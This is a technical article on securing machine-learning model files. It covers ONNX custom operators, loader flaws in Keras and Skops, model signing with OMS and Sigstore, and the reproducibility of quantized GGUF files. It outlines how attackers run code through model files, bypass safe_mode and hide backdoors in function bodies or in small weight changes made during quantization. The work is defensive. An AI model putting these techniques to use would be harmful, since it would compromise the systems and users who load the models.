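An ONNX graph is a list of nodes. Each node specifies an operator, the operator set it belongs to, the node's inputs and outputs, and any constant settings, called attributes. For example, a node might multiply "x" by "w" to produce "y", which later nodes can use. The ONNX specification requires every result in a graph to have a unique name and forbids cycles. The nodes must also be ordered so that each one uses only values that already exist. A checker can confirm all of this in one pass through the list.

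Each operator's definition specifies its inputs and outputs and their allowed types. This lets a checker follow types and shapes through the graph. If a matrix multiplication receives arrays of shape [2, 3] and [3, 4], the result has shape [2, 4]. If it receives [2, 3] and [4, 5], the file is invalid.

ONNX identifies each operator by a domain, a name and a version. Its example, com.acme.FastConv:3, is the FastConv operator that the company Acme introduced in version 3 of its own operator set. An empty domain means the standard set. A model file lists the version of each operator set it uses, and a parser applies each operator's latest definition up to that version. For example, the meaning of Softmax changed in version 13 of the standard set, so a model that uses version 14 gets the version 13 definition.

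Once ONNX has published an operator as stable, its meaning can't change. Even adding an optional attribute counts as a breaking change and requires a new version, although omitting the attribute would give the same result as before. The standard operator set still grows quickly. ONNX 1.0 came with version 1 of the set and ONNX 1.20.0 with version 25, and an example in ONNX's *API Reference* already shows version 28.

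A program must support every operator in the sets a model uses or reject the model. That is the right rule for a strict schema, but the versioning document cites the principle of being "liberal in what you accept from others" and allows programs to load a file despite breaking changes in its version. A program that receives files from strangers should reject such files.

The most useful security property of the standard operators is that they only calculate. The specification describes a graph as a computation without side effects, and a model that makes predictions should give the same output for the same input unless it uses random numbers. No standard operator needs to open a file or a network connection. This protects the machine, but an attacker can still corrupt the model's answers with a graph backdoor built entirely from standard operators. The standard set also includes loops, so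 a program still needs to limit how long a model may run.

### Where a custom operator gets its code

ONNX Runtime's *Custom operators* explains how to add an operator to ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's program for running ONNX models. The process has four steps:

1. The developer writes a C++ class that gives the operator's name and the number and types of its inputs and outputs. A second class, the kernel, does the calculation.
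2. The developer compiles both into a shared library, which is a .dll file on Windows or a .so file on Linux.
3. The application that will run the model registers this library with ONNX Runtime.
4. When ONNX Runtime finds a node with the operator's domain and name, it creates the kernel and calls it each time the model runs.

For a custom operator, the model file contains only a name and settings. According to ONNX's versioning rules, the specification doesn't cover how a program connects this name to an implementation, so two programs can run different code for the same name. ONNX planned a machine-readable document for each operator set, which a checker could at least have used to find out what inputs a custom operator expects. But according to the specification, no known implementation processes these documents.

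The library is native code, which the processor runs directly, and it has all the application's permissions. A demonstration called LobotoMl used this to create files on the machine that ran the model. According to OffSecML, a wiki about attacks on machine-learning systems, LobotoMl is difficult to use remotely because the victim also needs its shared library. An attacker who can deliver only a model file therefore can't use this method. It becomes dangerous if the release includes the library and the victim follows instructions to register it, or if a server automatically registers any library it finds in a model's folder.

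Hussain's BSides Las Vegas talk uses LobotoMl, an ONNX proof of concept, as an example of an overly complex input language. The ONNX file is no harder to parse than any other, but its effect depends on code outside the file.

An attacker can also use custom operators that the victim registered for a legitimate purpose. Suppose a company registers an image-decoding library that has a memory error in its decoder. Any model that runs with the same settings can call that decoder on hostile data. The company should therefore register each library only for the models that need it.

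### Standard operators that reach files

SavedModel, TensorFlow's own format for whole models, also stores a graph of named operators, but TensorFlow's standard operators include some that read files, write files and list the contents of folders. Janus and colleagues showed how an attacker can use these to make a graph that reads a file and returns its contents as the model's output, so anyone who can query the model can get the file. A graph can also write a program to a place where other software will later run it, which lets an attacker run arbitrary code even though SavedModel can't do so directly when TensorFlow executes it as a graph.

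Digregorio and colleagues cite another attack, TensorAbuse, which used legitimate TensorFlow functions to send network messages while the model made predictions. TensorFlow's developers say that loading an untrusted SavedModel is not secure.

A model that uses these operators would pass a check that allows only standard ones. A fixed list protects the user only if every operator on it is harmless, so a validator for SavedModel needs a shorter list than TensorFlow's own.

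TorchScript had a similar problem. JFrog's *Machine Learning Bug Bonanza* (2024) describes how a TorchScript model could call PyTorch's function for saving files, with a path chosen by the model's author, even if the user had turned on weights_only. The function could write only pickle files, but an attacker could use it to overwrite a pickle that another program was going to load. The model wrote the file when the user ran it, so a checker that only loaded the model would not have detected the write.

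### Lambda layers and registered objects

A Lambda layer in Keras is a convenient way for developers to add their own one-line calculation to a model, but it stores the function as a program inside the file, so safe_mode blocks it by default.

A registered custom object works more like an ONNX custom operator. The developer writes a class and marks it in the source code as one that Keras may load. The file stores the class's name and settings but not its code, so the recipient must have the same class in their own program. This is safer than a Lambda layer because the file can refer only to classes the recipient has already accepted. But the settings still come from the file, so the class must check them as carefully as a parser would.

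### Reasons to allow custom operators

New architectures appear faster than ONNX can standardise them. When a model contains a calculation with no standard equivalent, the developer has to rewrite it, leave it out or add an operator. Older kinds of model have the same problem. Digregorio and colleagues note that ONNX converters still don't support many scikit-learn models.

Custom operators can also make a model faster. A calculation built from ten standard operators may write ten intermediate results to memory, whereas a kernel written for a particular chip can do all ten steps at once. But speed alone doesn't require a new operator in the file. ONNX Runtime's *Plugin Execution Provider Libraries* describes plug-ins that run a model's operations on special hardware. These plug-ins are also native code, but the user chooses them independently of the model, and the file can use only standard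 operators.

A third use is to store preprocessing with the model. ONNX Runtime Extensions, a library of custom operators, includes tokenizers and functions for images and sound. It can convert GPT-2's tokenizer, for example, into an ONNX graph. An attacker then can't swap the tokenizer without changing the model, and users can't accidentally run the model with the wrong one. The recipient has to install the library, but one well-maintained library can serve many models.

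### What custom operators cost

A custom operator can hide almost anything from a checker. ONNX Runtime's documentation includes an example called OpenVINO_Wrapper, in which one node's attributes contain a complete image-recognition model in the format of OpenVINO, a different program for running models. The operator passes this model to OpenVINO. It accepts a variable number of inputs of mixed types so that it can work with any model. An ONNX checker can confirm that the graph is well formed, but it would need a parser for OpenVINO's format to examine the wrapped model.

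Custom operators may also break the rule that a model should keep no memory of earlier requests. The ONNX Runtime project suggests wrapping a standard operator in a custom one so that it can store inputs and outputs for later use. This is reasonable for a program with one user, but on a shared server it could let one person's data affect another's answer. The analysis by Küchler and colleagues can prove that a graph keeps users' data apart, but only with a description of what every operator does, including any custom ones.

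Each program that runs the model also needs its own implementation of a custom operator. Graphcore's *Custom operators* describes the steps for PopART, the company's software for its own chips. The developer writes classes for the operator, and more classes if the model will be trained, then compiles them into a library that links the operator's name to the code. A kernel written for ONNX Runtime would not work in PopART. Separate implementations may round or handle unusual inputs differently, so the same file can give different answers on different machines.

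Even on one server, libraries can conflict. *Custom Operations*, in NVIDIA's Triton server documentation, says that a library of PyTorch operators should be built with the same PyTorch version that Triton uses. If two libraries use the same name for different layers, Triton cannot handle the conflict. This is a security problem as well as an operational one, because the name is the only link between the file and the code.

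Other tools can do little with operators they don't recognize. Eclipse Aidge's *Aidge ONNX API* documents a function that passes unsupported parts of a graph to ONNX Runtime. The function skips custom operators with a warning because they have no ONNX definition. A warning is fine for experimenting with a model, but a security checker should reject the file.

### Strict-looking schemas that failed

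Keras and Skops both appeared to limit what their JSON descriptions could load. Digregorio and colleagues found that the limits failed in different ways.

CVE-2025-1550, the flaw that let a .keras file run operating-system commands, arose because Keras did not check that the object named in the file was a layer. If the object was an ordinary function, Keras called it with arguments taken from the file's description of how the layers were connected. This did not involve Lambda layers, so safe_mode did not prevent it.

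The list of trusted modules in Keras 3.9 left a gap because Keras itself contains many functions that its developers never meant for model files, including some that download files and change global settings. Even with safe_mode on, a Lambda layer could still refer to an existing function by name instead of storing code. In CVE-2025-9906, the researchers used such a reference to switch safe_mode off, after which Keras loaded further content without the protection. CVE-2025-8747 covers the use of Keras's own functions to download arbitrary files, a problem that Andrey Polkovnichenko of JFrog reported independently at about the same time.

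The next fix let a file fetch something from a module only if it was a KerasSaveable, the type Keras uses for objects that belong in a saved model. This rule is better because the type shows what a piece of code is for, while the module shows only where it is stored. The developers also blocked several internal functions by name, which is a useful extra precaution, but such a list covers only the functions somebody has thought of.

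Skops relies partly on the user. A function lists the types in a file that Skops does not trust by default. The user reviews the list and passes the approved types to the loader, which rejects everything else. This works only if the loader acts on the same names the user reviewed, and in two cases it did not.

| Flaw | What Skops checked | What Skops used | Fix in version 0.12.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
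| CVE-2025-54412 | The module and class fields together | The class field only, looked up in Python's operator module | The module field must say "operator" |
| CVE-2025-54413 | The module and class fields | A third field, naming the part of an object to fetch | Both fields must match the real object, and the user also sees the third field |

In the first case, an attacker could put the name of a harmless scikit-learn module in the file, so that the combined module and function name looked like part of the model. Skops ignored the module name and took the function from Python's operator module, which includes a function that can call any other. In the second, an attacker could start with a permitted object and move from it, part by part, to Python's built-in functions for running text as code. Loading the researchers' sample file required the user to approve only Python's ordinary integer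 type.

Both flaws resemble a parser differential inside a single program, because the check and the loader interpreted the same entry differently. A stricter JSON specification would not have helped, since the files were valid. A safer loader would look up each name once, check the object it finds and use that same object, so that no second lookup could give a different result.

Libraries other than Keras and Skops have had the same kind of flaw. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, examined affected libraries, including NVIDIA's NeMo, whose loaders create an object of the class named in a model file's metadata. The developers had used a function from Hydra, a configuration tool, and apparently overlooked that it accepts the name of any Python function, not just classes. Metadata in ordinary files contained only simple settings for the library's own classes, so the flaw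 did not show unless someone wrote a different name.

The safety of JSON therefore depends on what the loader does with it. A loader that only copies numbers from JSON into a table can do little harm, but one that turns names into functions has nearly the same power as pickle. JFrog describes a case in which a single field was enough to make loading a model unsafe. H2O, a machine-learning platform written in Java, read a model's training settings with Java's general method for restoring objects, which can run code in much the same way as pickle.

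### How users read a "safe" setting

Google's security team stopped treating safe_mode as a security boundary after the report of CVE-2025-9906, so it declined to act on the legacy fallback, CVE-2025-9905. It told the researchers that the name may have been a poor choice and that a truly safe mode isn't really possible in Python for this purpose, because "models are code". It also said that it did not speak for the Keras developers, who did fix the fallback. Users can expect the Keras developers to fix known bypasses, but Google has not promised that safe_mode will withstand an attack.

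Most people who load models seem to expect more than that. The survey by Digregorio and colleagues mentioned earlier had 62 participants, and its results cover the 53 who had experience with models. Machine learning was the main field for 33 of them, and cybersecurity for nine. Without revealing that the survey was about security, the researchers showed participants four short programs and asked how comfortable they would be running each one, on a scale from 1 to 10, and why.

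| Program | Average comfort | Worried about arbitrary code |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe_mode off | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, safe_mode on | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, weights_only off | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, weights_only on | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

Four of the nine cybersecurity specialists still worried about Keras with safe_mode on, compared with four of the other 44 participants. People apparently don't learn to doubt the setting from working with models.

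The PyTorch results suggest that a setting's name affects whether people see a risk. With weights_only off, PyTorch loads an unrestricted pickle, which is at least as dangerous as Keras with safe_mode off, but only 28 people worried about code, compared with 44 for Keras. "safe_mode=False" reads like a warning, while "weights_only=False" sounds like a choice about what to load. With weights_only on, participants also had to supply the architecture's code separately, and some may reasonably have seen this as a risk.

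Statistical tests indicate that the changes in comfort are very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.000000003 for Keras and 0.005 for PyTorch). But the researchers recruited participants through social media and direct contact, so the exact percentages may not apply to other users. Designers can still apply the finding by naming a setting after what it does. "block_stored_functions" would be a clumsier name than "safe_mode", but it would not suggest protection against other threats.

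### Between a closed list and arbitrary code

When possible, the cleanest solution is to rewrite the custom operator using standard ones. ONNX supports this with functions. A function names a small graph of other operators, called its body, and the file contains both the name and the body. A program that doesn't implement the function can run the body instead, and a checker can read it.

The specification also allows a program to replace the body with its own optimised kernel of the same name. An attacker could exploit this by giving a function the name of a well-known operator and putting a backdoor in its body, although no attack of this kind seems to be publicly known. If the checker's software has its own kernel for that name, the model passes every test, while a server without the kernel runs the backdoor. To prevent this, the user can replace each function with its body before checking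 the model, and then run exactly that version. However, the server may then fail to recognise the operator and so not use its fast kernel.

An allowlist permits certain custom operators and rejects the rest. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT LITERT 300* describes a simple version for LiteRT (formerly TensorFlow Lite). The company's scanner, Guardian, reports any operator that is neither a standard TensorFlow operator nor built into LiteRT. A company that uses custom operators needs a more precise list that gives each operator's domain, name and version, along with the cryptographic hash of the approved library. If the list gave only the name, a different library could supply an operator with the same name. Someone has to update the hash whenever the library changes, and a rushed update can let an unreviewed version through.

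Publishers can also distribute operators as separate, digitally signed packages. The user installs the package once, and model files refer to it without containing any code. This lets users decide whether to trust native code separately from whether to load a particular model. The signature shows who approved the package, but not whether it is free of mistakes. The publisher also has to maintain a build for every supported system. Supporting two operating systems, two types of processor and three versions of the program that runs the model means testing and signing 12 builds.

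If a company has to run an operator it can't fully review, it can isolate the model from the network and from files it doesn't need. Isolation limits what native code can steal or damage, whatever the model's format, but it doesn't make the model's answers trustworthy. It can also be difficult to combine with graphics processors, because the isolated program needs access to the hardware's driver, a large piece of software that an attacker might exploit.

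### An example: a new attention operator

Suppose a research group has built a language model with a new form of attention, the calculation that lets a model relate each piece of text, or token, to earlier ones. Ordinary attention calculates a score for every pair of tokens. In the new form, each token considers only the latest 1,024 tokens, including itself, and the model adds a learned number to each score depending on the distance between the two tokens. For tokens i and j in one attention head, the score is

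s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d + b(i − j), where 0 ≤ i − j < 1,024.

Here q(i) and k(j) are lists of d numbers that the model calculates for the two tokens, and b contains the learned numbers. Softmax then turns each token's scores into proportions. A company wants to run the model in ONNX on documents of 32,768 tokens. Version 23 of the standard operator set added an Attention operator, but it had no setting for such a window.

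The group can write the new attention entirely in standard operators, because it consists of multiplication, addition and Softmax. The simplest way is to calculate all the scores and then exclude those outside the window, but this wastes a lot of memory because 31 of every 32 scores are unnecessary.

A better version divides the document into 32 blocks of 1,024 tokens. Since the window never reaches back beyond the previous block, the program scores each token against only the 2,048 tokens in its own block and the previous one. The total is 32 × 1,024 × 2,048 = 67,108,864 scores per head. The table shows the memory for one layer with 32 heads, assuming each score takes two bytes and the program stores them all at once.

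| Method | Scores per head | Memory per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard operators, all pairs | 1,073,741,824 | 68.7 GB |
| Standard operators, in blocks | 67,108,864 | 4.3 GB |
| Only the scores inside the window | about 33,554,432 | 2.1 GB |

A custom kernel could use less than 2.1 GB by calculating a few scores at a time and discarding them, and it would probably also be faster. But the table shows that a custom operator's advantage over standard ones depends heavily on how well the standard version is written. The kernel looks indispensable compared with the simple version, but the block version needs only about twice the minimum number of scores.

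To publish a custom operator instead, the group would have to write code to export the operator from PyTorch, a definition of its inputs and outputs, and a kernel for ONNX Runtime. ONNX Runtime's guide to exporting PyTorch models describes these steps. Users of other programs would need further kernels. If the group wrote only a CPU kernel, ONNX Runtime would have to copy data from the GPU to the CPU and back in every layer, which could cancel much of the gain in speed.

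An allowlist would require the company to review the kernel's C++ code and every update to it. That might be worthwhile for a model it uses every day, but not for one it only wants to try. With a signed package, the company wouldn't have to compile the code itself. However, a small research group may not be able to keep a dozen builds up to date, and the company would still be trusting code it hadn't read.

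Isolating only the new operator would be a poor choice because too much data would have to move between processes. If the model uses 4,096 numbers per token, each layer has to send three arrays of 32,768 × 4,096 numbers to the isolated process and receive one back. At two bytes per number, that is about 1.07 GB per layer and 34 GB for a 32-layer model. Isolating the whole model avoids this because only the document and the answer are transferred.

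The group should therefore publish the block version as an ONNX function. This takes some extra memory and perhaps a few days of work, but anyone can run and inspect the model without new native code. The company can start with this version, fully expanded into standard operators, and measure whether it is fast enough.

If it isn't, the company can build a custom kernel from reviewed source code, register it for this model only and compare its outputs with those of the standard version. The two versions add numbers in a different order, so their results will differ slightly and the company has to set a small tolerance in advance. The tests should include documents of 1,023, 1,024 and 1,025 tokens, because a mistake at the edge of the window would not show up in shorter ones.

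## Checksums, hashes and digital signatures

A parser can enforce every rule of a format and still load the wrong model, because an attacker can replace one well-formed file with another. To detect the replacement, the recipient has to compare the file with a value the attacker couldn't change. Checksums, cryptographic hashes and digital signatures all provide a value to compare with, but they stop different attackers.

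CRC-32, a common checksum, reduces a file of any length to 32 bits. If a faulty disk damages the file at random, the chance that its checksum stays the same is about 1 in 4.3 billion. But anyone who alters the file deliberately can recalculate the checksum, or choose four bytes of the file so that the checksum doesn't change.

SHA-256 is a cryptographic hash function that computes a 256-bit value from a file, and nobody knows a feasible way to find a second file with the same value. An attacker therefore can't alter the file without changing its hash, but may be able to give the recipient a false hash to compare it with. The hash protects the file only if the recipient gets the hash by a route the attacker doesn't control.

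To make a digital signature, the publisher hashes the data and combines the result with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can create one. The publisher can send the signature with the files, because the check fails if an attacker alters either. Users need a trusted channel only for the public key, which is short and rarely changes.

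| Tool | Accidental damage | Attacker replaces the file | Attacker replaces the file and the value beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRC-32 | Detects it | Misses a forged match | Misses it |
| SHA-256 | Detects it | Detects it | Misses it |
| Digital signature | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it, if the recipient already has the right public key |

Python's warning about pickle, which Trail of Bits quotes, recommends HMAC, which mixes a secret key into a hash. Anyone who can check an HMAC can also create one, so it suits a company protecting its own stored models but not a public release.

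### What the five formats contain

In 2021, Trail of Bits knew of no model format that included a checksum of the model. The five formats still have very few such checks.

| Format | Built-in value | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | CRC-32 | Each file stored in the ZIP archive |
| .keras | CRC-32 | Each file stored in the ZIP archive |
| ONNX | SHA-1 hash, optional | Weights kept in separate files |
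| safetensors | None | Nothing |
| GGUF | None | Nothing |

PyTorch and .keras files are ZIP archives, which record a CRC-32 for each stored file. Python's ZIP module, which Keras uses, raises an error if the value is wrong. PyTorch has a setting that skips the CRC-32 calculation when saving, and torch.load still opens the resulting files. Neither behavior matters much for security, since an attacker would write a correct CRC-32.

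The SHA-1 value for an ONNX model's external weights is stored in the model file, but programs don't have to check it. SHA-1 is also outdated. Since 2017, researchers have been able to produce two different files with the same value. A malicious publisher could use such a pair to submit one weights file for checking and give users the other.

llama.cpp includes a separate tool, gguf-hash, which calculates a hash for each tensor in a GGUF file and one for all of them together. This is useful for finding out which tensors differ between two files. But the tool hashes only tensor data, so its result would not have changed when the attackers of November 2026 altered their chat templates. To detect that change, a user has to hash the whole file.

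### Values inside or beside the file

If a repository contains both model.safetensors and a text file with its SHA-256 hash, an attacker who steals the publisher's password can replace both, and the new hash will match the new file. Putting the hash inside the model file or in its name is no better. Trail of Bits points out that some libraries, including TensorFlow, can verify a checksum taken from the downloaded file's name, which an attacker can easily forge. The publisher should put the hash somewhere with separate access controls, such as the company's own website, so that the attacker has to break into two places.

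A digital signature doesn't have this problem, so a publisher could embed one in the model file, and it would stay with the file when someone copied it. However, the signature can't cover the bytes that store it, so the format must define exactly which bytes to leave out. An embedded signature also can't easily cover the other files in the release.

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition for AI security, recommends detached signatures, which are stored in a separate file. The main reason is that embedding signatures in model files would require changes to every format, and the number of formats keeps growing. A detached signature works with any format and can cover a whole folder, but users may lose it when they copy only the weights.

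An attacker who alters a model file can also remove either kind of signature. A program that accepts unsigned models will then load the altered file, so the recipient has to decide in advance which publishers' models must be signed.

### Publishing a signed release

A publisher should sign a manifest of the complete release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes the common practice of signing only some files, such as the weights, while people continue to edit the templates and metadata. The paper's attack works through the unsigned parts. It would fail if the publisher signed everything and the user's software verified the whole release when running the model, but this is rare on open hubs.

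The publisher can proceed as follows:

1. Collect the final files in one folder. These include the weights, configuration, tokenizer, chat template and any program code. Delete files that users no longer need, especially old pickle files.
2. Add a small text file with the model's name, release number and date, so that the signature covers them too.
3. Hash each file and write its path and hash in the manifest. The manifest needs a fixed order and layout, so that the same files always produce the same manifest.
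4. Sign the manifest.
5. Upload the folder and the signature, and record the exact revision that the hub assigns to the upload.
6. Publish this revision and the public key or signing identity on the company's own website, along with instructions for finding out whether the company has withdrawn a key or a release.

On hubs that use Git, a revision's identifier is a hash of the repository's contents, including the signature file, so the signature has to be created before the revision.

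CoSAI advises publishers to sign a model as early as possible, ideally at the end of training, because an insider could alter it before publication. A second signature at publication can confirm that the company approved the release.

If an attacker steals a long-lived private key, the publisher has to tell users to stop trusting it. Recipients' programs should check a list of revoked keys, and refuse to install a new model if they can't get a current copy of the list. The publisher also needs a list of withdrawn releases, since a model signed with a key that was never stolen may still turn out to have a serious flaw.

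### OpenSSF Model Signing and Sigstore

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) developed a standard for the signed manifest, called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), with companies including Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a single detached file that works with models of any format and size.

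The file has three layers. The innermost lists paths and hashes in the format of in-toto, a system for recording steps in software production. An envelope around it contains the signature. The outer layer, a Sigstore bundle, adds what the recipient needs to check the signature, such as a certificate. The publisher can sign with an ordinary key, a company certificate or Sigstore.

Sigstore is an open-source project that lets developers sign software without looking after a private key for years. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) describes its main parts. In outline, signing a model works like this:

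1. The publisher logs in through an identity provider, such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. The provider issues a token confirming the publisher's identity.
2. The signing program creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to the identity for a few minutes.
4. The program signs the manifest, then discards the private key.
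5. Rekor, a public log, records the signature and the certificate. The log is append-only, which means that nobody can quietly remove an entry.

An attacker who later breaks into the publisher's computer will find no signing key. The certificate has expired by the time most people check the signature, but a trusted timestamp shows that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid.

When verifying a Sigstore signature, the recipient has to specify the signer's expected identity and identity provider. Anyone with a Google account can produce a valid Sigstore signature, so a valid signature alone doesn't show that a model came from a particular company. For example, IBM's *Signature verification* tells users to check that Granite.Preview@ibm.com signed its Granite models, with IBM's own service as the identity provider. Users should get these details from the company's official site,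 because an attacker who copies the model's page on a hub can substitute a different address.

An attacker who takes over the publisher's account can still sign as the publisher. The log doesn't prevent this, but a publisher who watches it can notice the false entry. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation of the main OMS program, advises signers to watch the log for their own identity.

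The log also doesn't record where people got the file. As *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out, uploading the same signed software to two registries produces identical signatures. This is often convenient for models, because users can check a copy from any mirror. But someone can also offer an old release on a new site, and its signature will still be valid.

### Adoption by 2026

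NVIDIA is the clearest example of regular use. According to CoSAI, every model NVIDIA has published in its NGC Catalog since March 2025 has an OMS signature. Sigstore dates the catalog's adoption of OMS to July 2025. Models signed between those dates may have used a trial version of the format, since Sigstore's *Releases* mentions experimental signatures that were already in production systems.

Other publishers' signing is less mature. IBM calls its Granite signatures experimental and warns of breaking changes. Red Hat released version 1.0.1 of its edition of the signing program in April 2026, still labelled a "Tech Preview", according to PyPI (2026), the main Python software repository.

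Google has tested a more convenient method on Kaggle, its hub for models and datasets. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes the prototype, in which the hub signs each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity. Many more people would probably sign their models if it took no effort. However, an attacker who controls a hub like this could sign altered models in any user's name. The public log would show these signatures, but signing before upload, under an identity the hub doesn't manage, gives stronger protection.

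Hugging Face lets users sign Git commits, the recorded changes to a repository. The signature covers the repository's history and isn't included when someone copies the folder. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that Hugging Face didn't make users' public keys available, so outsiders couldn't reliably check signatures with the usual Git command. The researchers had to rely on the "verified" mark on the website, which comes from the same hub that delivers the files.

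### Accepting a signed release

The recipient should pin the download to an exact revision. On Hugging Face, a name such as "main" refers to whatever the repository currently contains, while a full commit identifier always refers to the same contents. People who had pinned a clean revision of the GGUF models in November 2026 would not have received the altered templates. Pinning would also have closed the timing gap in Diffusers. The recipient still has to hash the files, because a compromised hub could send different files for that revision.

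The downloaded folder must match the manifest exactly, because an attacker could leave every signed file untouched and add an unsigned pickle that some programs load instead of the safetensors file. The OMS program's `--ignore_unsigned_files` option accepts extra files, which is convenient for someone who keeps notes in the folder but unsafe if the loader chooses files by name. It is better to copy only the listed files to a clean folder and verify that copy.

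Recipients should also check which paths the program ignores. Since version 1.1.0, the signature can record which files the publisher left out, and the verifier can skip them automatically. ralphbean (2025) proposed also leaving out certain types of signature file by default, so that people could add further signed statements to a model without invalidating the first. This seems reasonable as long as no loader treats an ignored file as part of the model.

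The program must then load the same bytes it verified. If it checks a file in a shared folder and opens it again later, another user may have replaced the file in between. The verified copy should be in a folder that nobody else can write to. It has to stay there unchanged while the model runs, because many programs read a safetensors file from disk as they need it instead of copying it into memory first.

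A valid signature doesn't show that a release is current. Suppose release 4 of a model has a dangerous chat template, which the publisher corrects in release 5. The signature on release 4 remains valid, so an attacker who controls a mirror can offer it to people who ask for the latest version. To prevent this rollback, the user's program should remember the highest release number it has accepted and refuse a lower one. A new user's program has no earlier number to compare, so it has to get the current one from the publisher, ideally in a signed notice with an expiry date. Someone who needs an old release, for example to reproduce an experiment, can make an exception for that exact hash.

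The verifier can also fail. In version 1.0 of the OMS program, the command-line tool could report success and return the exit code for success even when verification had failed. An automated system that relied on this code would have accepted an altered model. Sigstore fixed the mistake in version 1.0.1. A simple way to catch such errors is to change one byte in a copy of the model and confirm that the system rejects it.

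### The cost of hashing

A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up

70,000,000,000 × 2 = 140,000,000,000 bytes, or 140 GB.

Hashing a 140 GB model file with SHA-256 takes 70 seconds at 2 GB per second, a plausible speed for one processor core with built-in SHA-256 instructions. That is acceptable after a download but annoying if a server has to do it every time it starts.

Some hash functions are much slower. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) measured hashing times of up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights that took up 8,623 MB in their tests. At that rate, about 0.33 GB per second, the 140 GB model would take seven minutes. The slowest function was presumably SHA-3. SHA-256 was faster because modern processors have special instructions for it.

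Hashing is slow partly because SHA-256 works through a file in order. It combines each block of data with the result from the previous block, so a second core can't start in the middle. The simplest solution is to divide the model into parts and hash them separately. The OMS program supports this, with parts of 1 GB by default, so the 140 GB model would have 140 of them. Eight cores could finish in just under nine seconds if the disk could supply 16 GB per second. With a disk that reads 7 GB per second, hashing would take at least 20 seconds, because reading the model alone takes that long.

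A Merkle tree combines the hashes of the parts into one. For four parts with the hashes h1 to h4, the root is

H(H(h1, h2), H(h3, h4)),

where H is the hash function. If only the third part changes, the program has to recalculate h3, the hash of the pair (h3, h4) and the root, but none of the others. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes this for models that change repeatedly. The root differs from the ordinary SHA-256 hash of the same file, so the manifest has to state which method and part size the publisher used.

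Merkle trees also suit graphics processors, which can hash thousands of parts at once. On an NVIDIA RTX A6000, Gan and Ghodsi's fastest version was between 11 and 269 times as fast as an ordinary program on the main processor, and it used 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL. Signing adds almost no time, since the publisher signs a short list of hashes instead of the weights. Signing a single hash took 9 milliseconds.

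The Sentry system hashes a model's weights after loading them into the graphics processor's memory. Because it checks the numbers the model will use, it protects against changes made to the file up to that point. But by then the parser has processed the file, so a pickle file could have run its code. A file that might be built to attack the parser also needs a check before loading.

### What a valid signature leaves open

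A digital signature shows that the holder of a key approved a file's bytes, but not that those bytes are safe to load. A signed file can still be a polyglot or cause a parser differential, so the recipient has to validate it as strictly as an unsigned one.

If someone plants a backdoor by poisoning the training data or altering the weights before the publisher signs them, the signature covers the backdoor too. CoSAI describes a signature as a claim by a named party, which the recipient can choose to believe. If the claim turns out to be false, the recipient knows whom to stop trusting, which helps after an incident but doesn't prevent the first one.

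### Signatures across conversions

Many people run a smaller version of a model that someone other than the original developer made by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. GGUF files often divide the weights into blocks and store each weight as a small whole number, with a shared scale for each block. Quantization changes the bytes and therefore the hash, so the developer's signature on the original files doesn't apply to the quantized version.

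Converting a model from PyTorch's format to safetensors changes the file's hash, but the numbers in each tensor may stay the same. Hashes of individual tensors could then confirm that no tensor was lost or altered. The current OMS program hashes only files and parts of files, although its documentation mentions tensors as a possible unit. Quantization changes the numbers as well, so it needs a different solution.

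The person who quantizes a model can sign the result. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that this signature proves who made the new file but not that it came from the original model. A dishonest person could add a backdoor during quantization and still produce a valid signature. To check the work, somebody has to quantize the original again and compare the hashes.

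Liu and Tsai examined how often published information makes this possible. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and excluded two that contained no GGUF weights. By a generous count, the source weights and any calibration data were available for 148 of the remaining 198. None recorded all the inputs, because every one left out details of how the quantization program had been compiled. GGUF has no field for these details, and only 19 model descriptions gave the version of llama.cpp.

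Compilation can change a quantized file because it affects rounding. Some processors calculate a × b + c in one step and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 rounds to 5.61, and subtracting 5.60 leaves 0.01. Rounding only at the end gives 0.00880. Such differences can lead the program to choose another scale for a block, which changes the stored weights. Liu and Tsai quantized the same model on an Apple computer and a Linux computer with different types of processor, and three of four quantization types produced different files. After they switched off the combined calculation with a compiler setting, all four matched, and the effect on the model's quality was too small to distinguish from chance.

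They then tried to reproduce eight published files from four repositories. The model descriptions gave enough information to reproduce only one. They reproduced seven on the Linux computer when they had the right compiler setting and a list of every tensor's quantization type. They needed the list because a label such as "Q4_K_M" doesn't determine the type of each tensor.

Some quantization programs use statistics from calibration data, called an importance matrix, to decide which weights need the most precision. Liu and Tsai recalculated a published matrix from the same text, but none of its 186 entries matched the original exactly. The differences were typically only about 0.005 percent, yet using the new matrix changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. The publisher therefore has to supply the matrix itself, and the signed record should include its hash.

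An approximate comparison would be easier, but an attacker can hide changes within the tolerance. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, Liu and Tsai found that about two million small, evenly spread changes could pass as ordinary rounding differences if the checker didn't know how the file had been made. They also altered the numbers for a single word so slightly that none of their statistical tests detected the change. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". Checking a random sample doesn't solve this either, because if only one block is wrong, checking 1 percent of the blocks finds it 1 percent of the time.

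A model's full history therefore needs a signed record for each step:

| Step | Signer | Contents of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Original release | Developer | Hash of every file |
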